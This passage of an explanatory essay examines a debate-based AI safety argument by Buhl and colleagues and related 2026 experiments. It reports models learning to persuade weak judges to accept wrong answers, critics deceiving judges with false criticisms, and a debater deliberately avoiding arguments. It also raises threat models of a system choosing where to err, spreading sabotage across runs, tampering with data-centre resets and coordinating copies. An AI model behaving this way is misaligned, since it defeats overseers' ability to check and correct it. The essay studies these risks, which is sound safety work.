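Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs during training. Suppose a counterargument would expose a lie, but Bob uses it with probability 10⁻⁹ in each debate. In a million debates, the chance that it appears at all is about 0.1 per cent. Training could converge without it, whether Bob was deliberately avoiding the argument or had never found it.

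Claim 3 therefore needs an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the models aren't missing strategies that would earn much more reward. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to obtain one and call this a major gap. They suggest sampling many answers from a trusted model and using the best as a minimum standard for what the trained model should have discovered. They also suggest ways to use the model's internal workings to predict whether more exploration would increase its reward.

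They also suggest freezing Alice and continuing to train Bob. If Alice's payoff falls, Bob had missed something. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the same system plays both roles in this design, and a Bob that deliberately avoids an argument may keep avoiding it however long he trains. An independently trained Bob would be a better test, though the Go experiments show that a policy can withstand one set of opponents and lose to the next.

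### Whether winning means being right

Even an exact equilibrium produces correct answers only if the judge rewards them. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes by judges to average out over training, but the models would learn to exploit systematic mistakes. They consider good human judgement one of the hardest parts of the argument. The prover-estimator rules also don't stop Alice from using the same term in different senses in different subclaims.

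Recent training experiments support this concern about judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker, frozen model judged whether each solution was right. When the model trained without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned to persuade the judge to accept wrong answers. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with a critic, 72.6 per cent without one, and 77.3 per cent when training used the correct answers.

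But in early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, and a learning rate four times lower kept training stable. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads to exploiting the judge by default. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic still learned to deceive the judge with false criticisms. Kenton and colleagues measured accuracy, reward and the judge's reliability, so their results don't show how close the two players came to equilibrium.

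*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on code and logic puzzles and found that it helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening position, and rebuttals made no difference. If rebuttals matter as little in other settings, models may gain little from the long exchanges that the theory relies on.

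Human judges seem to benefit from debate, but they remain unreliable. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science and technology. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the false statement didn't help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although that fall could be chance. The debaters had not been trained to debate, so the experiment doesn't show how judges would fare against models that had learned to exploit them.

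The claim that lying is harder has some direct support. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models were most persuasive when they defended what they believed, though they sometimes produced more elaborate and higher-quality arguments for the opposite side.

### Ten errors in a thousand actions

Suppose all these claims hold and the system errs in 1 per cent of its actions. For the prover-estimator theorem to give this error rate, epsilon would have to be 0.002. Buhl and colleagues plan to keep the rate from rising by continuing debate training while the system is in use.

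At a 1% error rate, a system that takes 1,000 actions before its data centre is reset makes 10 errors on average. This is unacceptable if a single error can do serious damage. The argument therefore applies only in low-stakes settings, where it takes many bad actions to cause unacceptable harm. Buhl and colleagues call this number of actions Z.

If errors were independent, a moderate Z would be enough. The chance of 20 or more errors in 1,000 actions would be about 0.3 per cent, and the chance of 30 or more would be less than one in a million.

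But a system that made 20 errors in half its runs and none in the others would also average 10. If 20 errors are enough to cause harm (Z = 20), that system could cause harm in half its runs. In general, Markov's inequality only limits the chance of Z or more errors to 10/Z. That limit is still 1 per cent if harm requires all 1,000 actions to be bad.

Ordinary errors can cluster because one misunderstanding may cause errors throughout a task. A system with harmful goals could also choose where to err. Training removes the errors that judges notice, so the remaining ones may be those that judges are worst at detecting, and the system could make them in the actions that matter most. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error does as much damage as possible. But a limit on the average error rate doesn't limit the number of errors in one run, so the developer also needs evidence about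 how errors cluster.

Repeated checks have the same weakness. Buhl and colleagues propose accepting a research paper only if it passes several debates, but a flaw that all the judges miss because of a shared bias could get through every time.

Errors can also add up across runs. After 100 runs, the system has made about 1,000 errors, and a system attempting sabotage could spread the work across them. Resetting the data centre is meant to prevent this by erasing anything one run leaves for the next. Buhl and colleagues concede that the system might interfere with the reset, or that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating because they reason in the same way.
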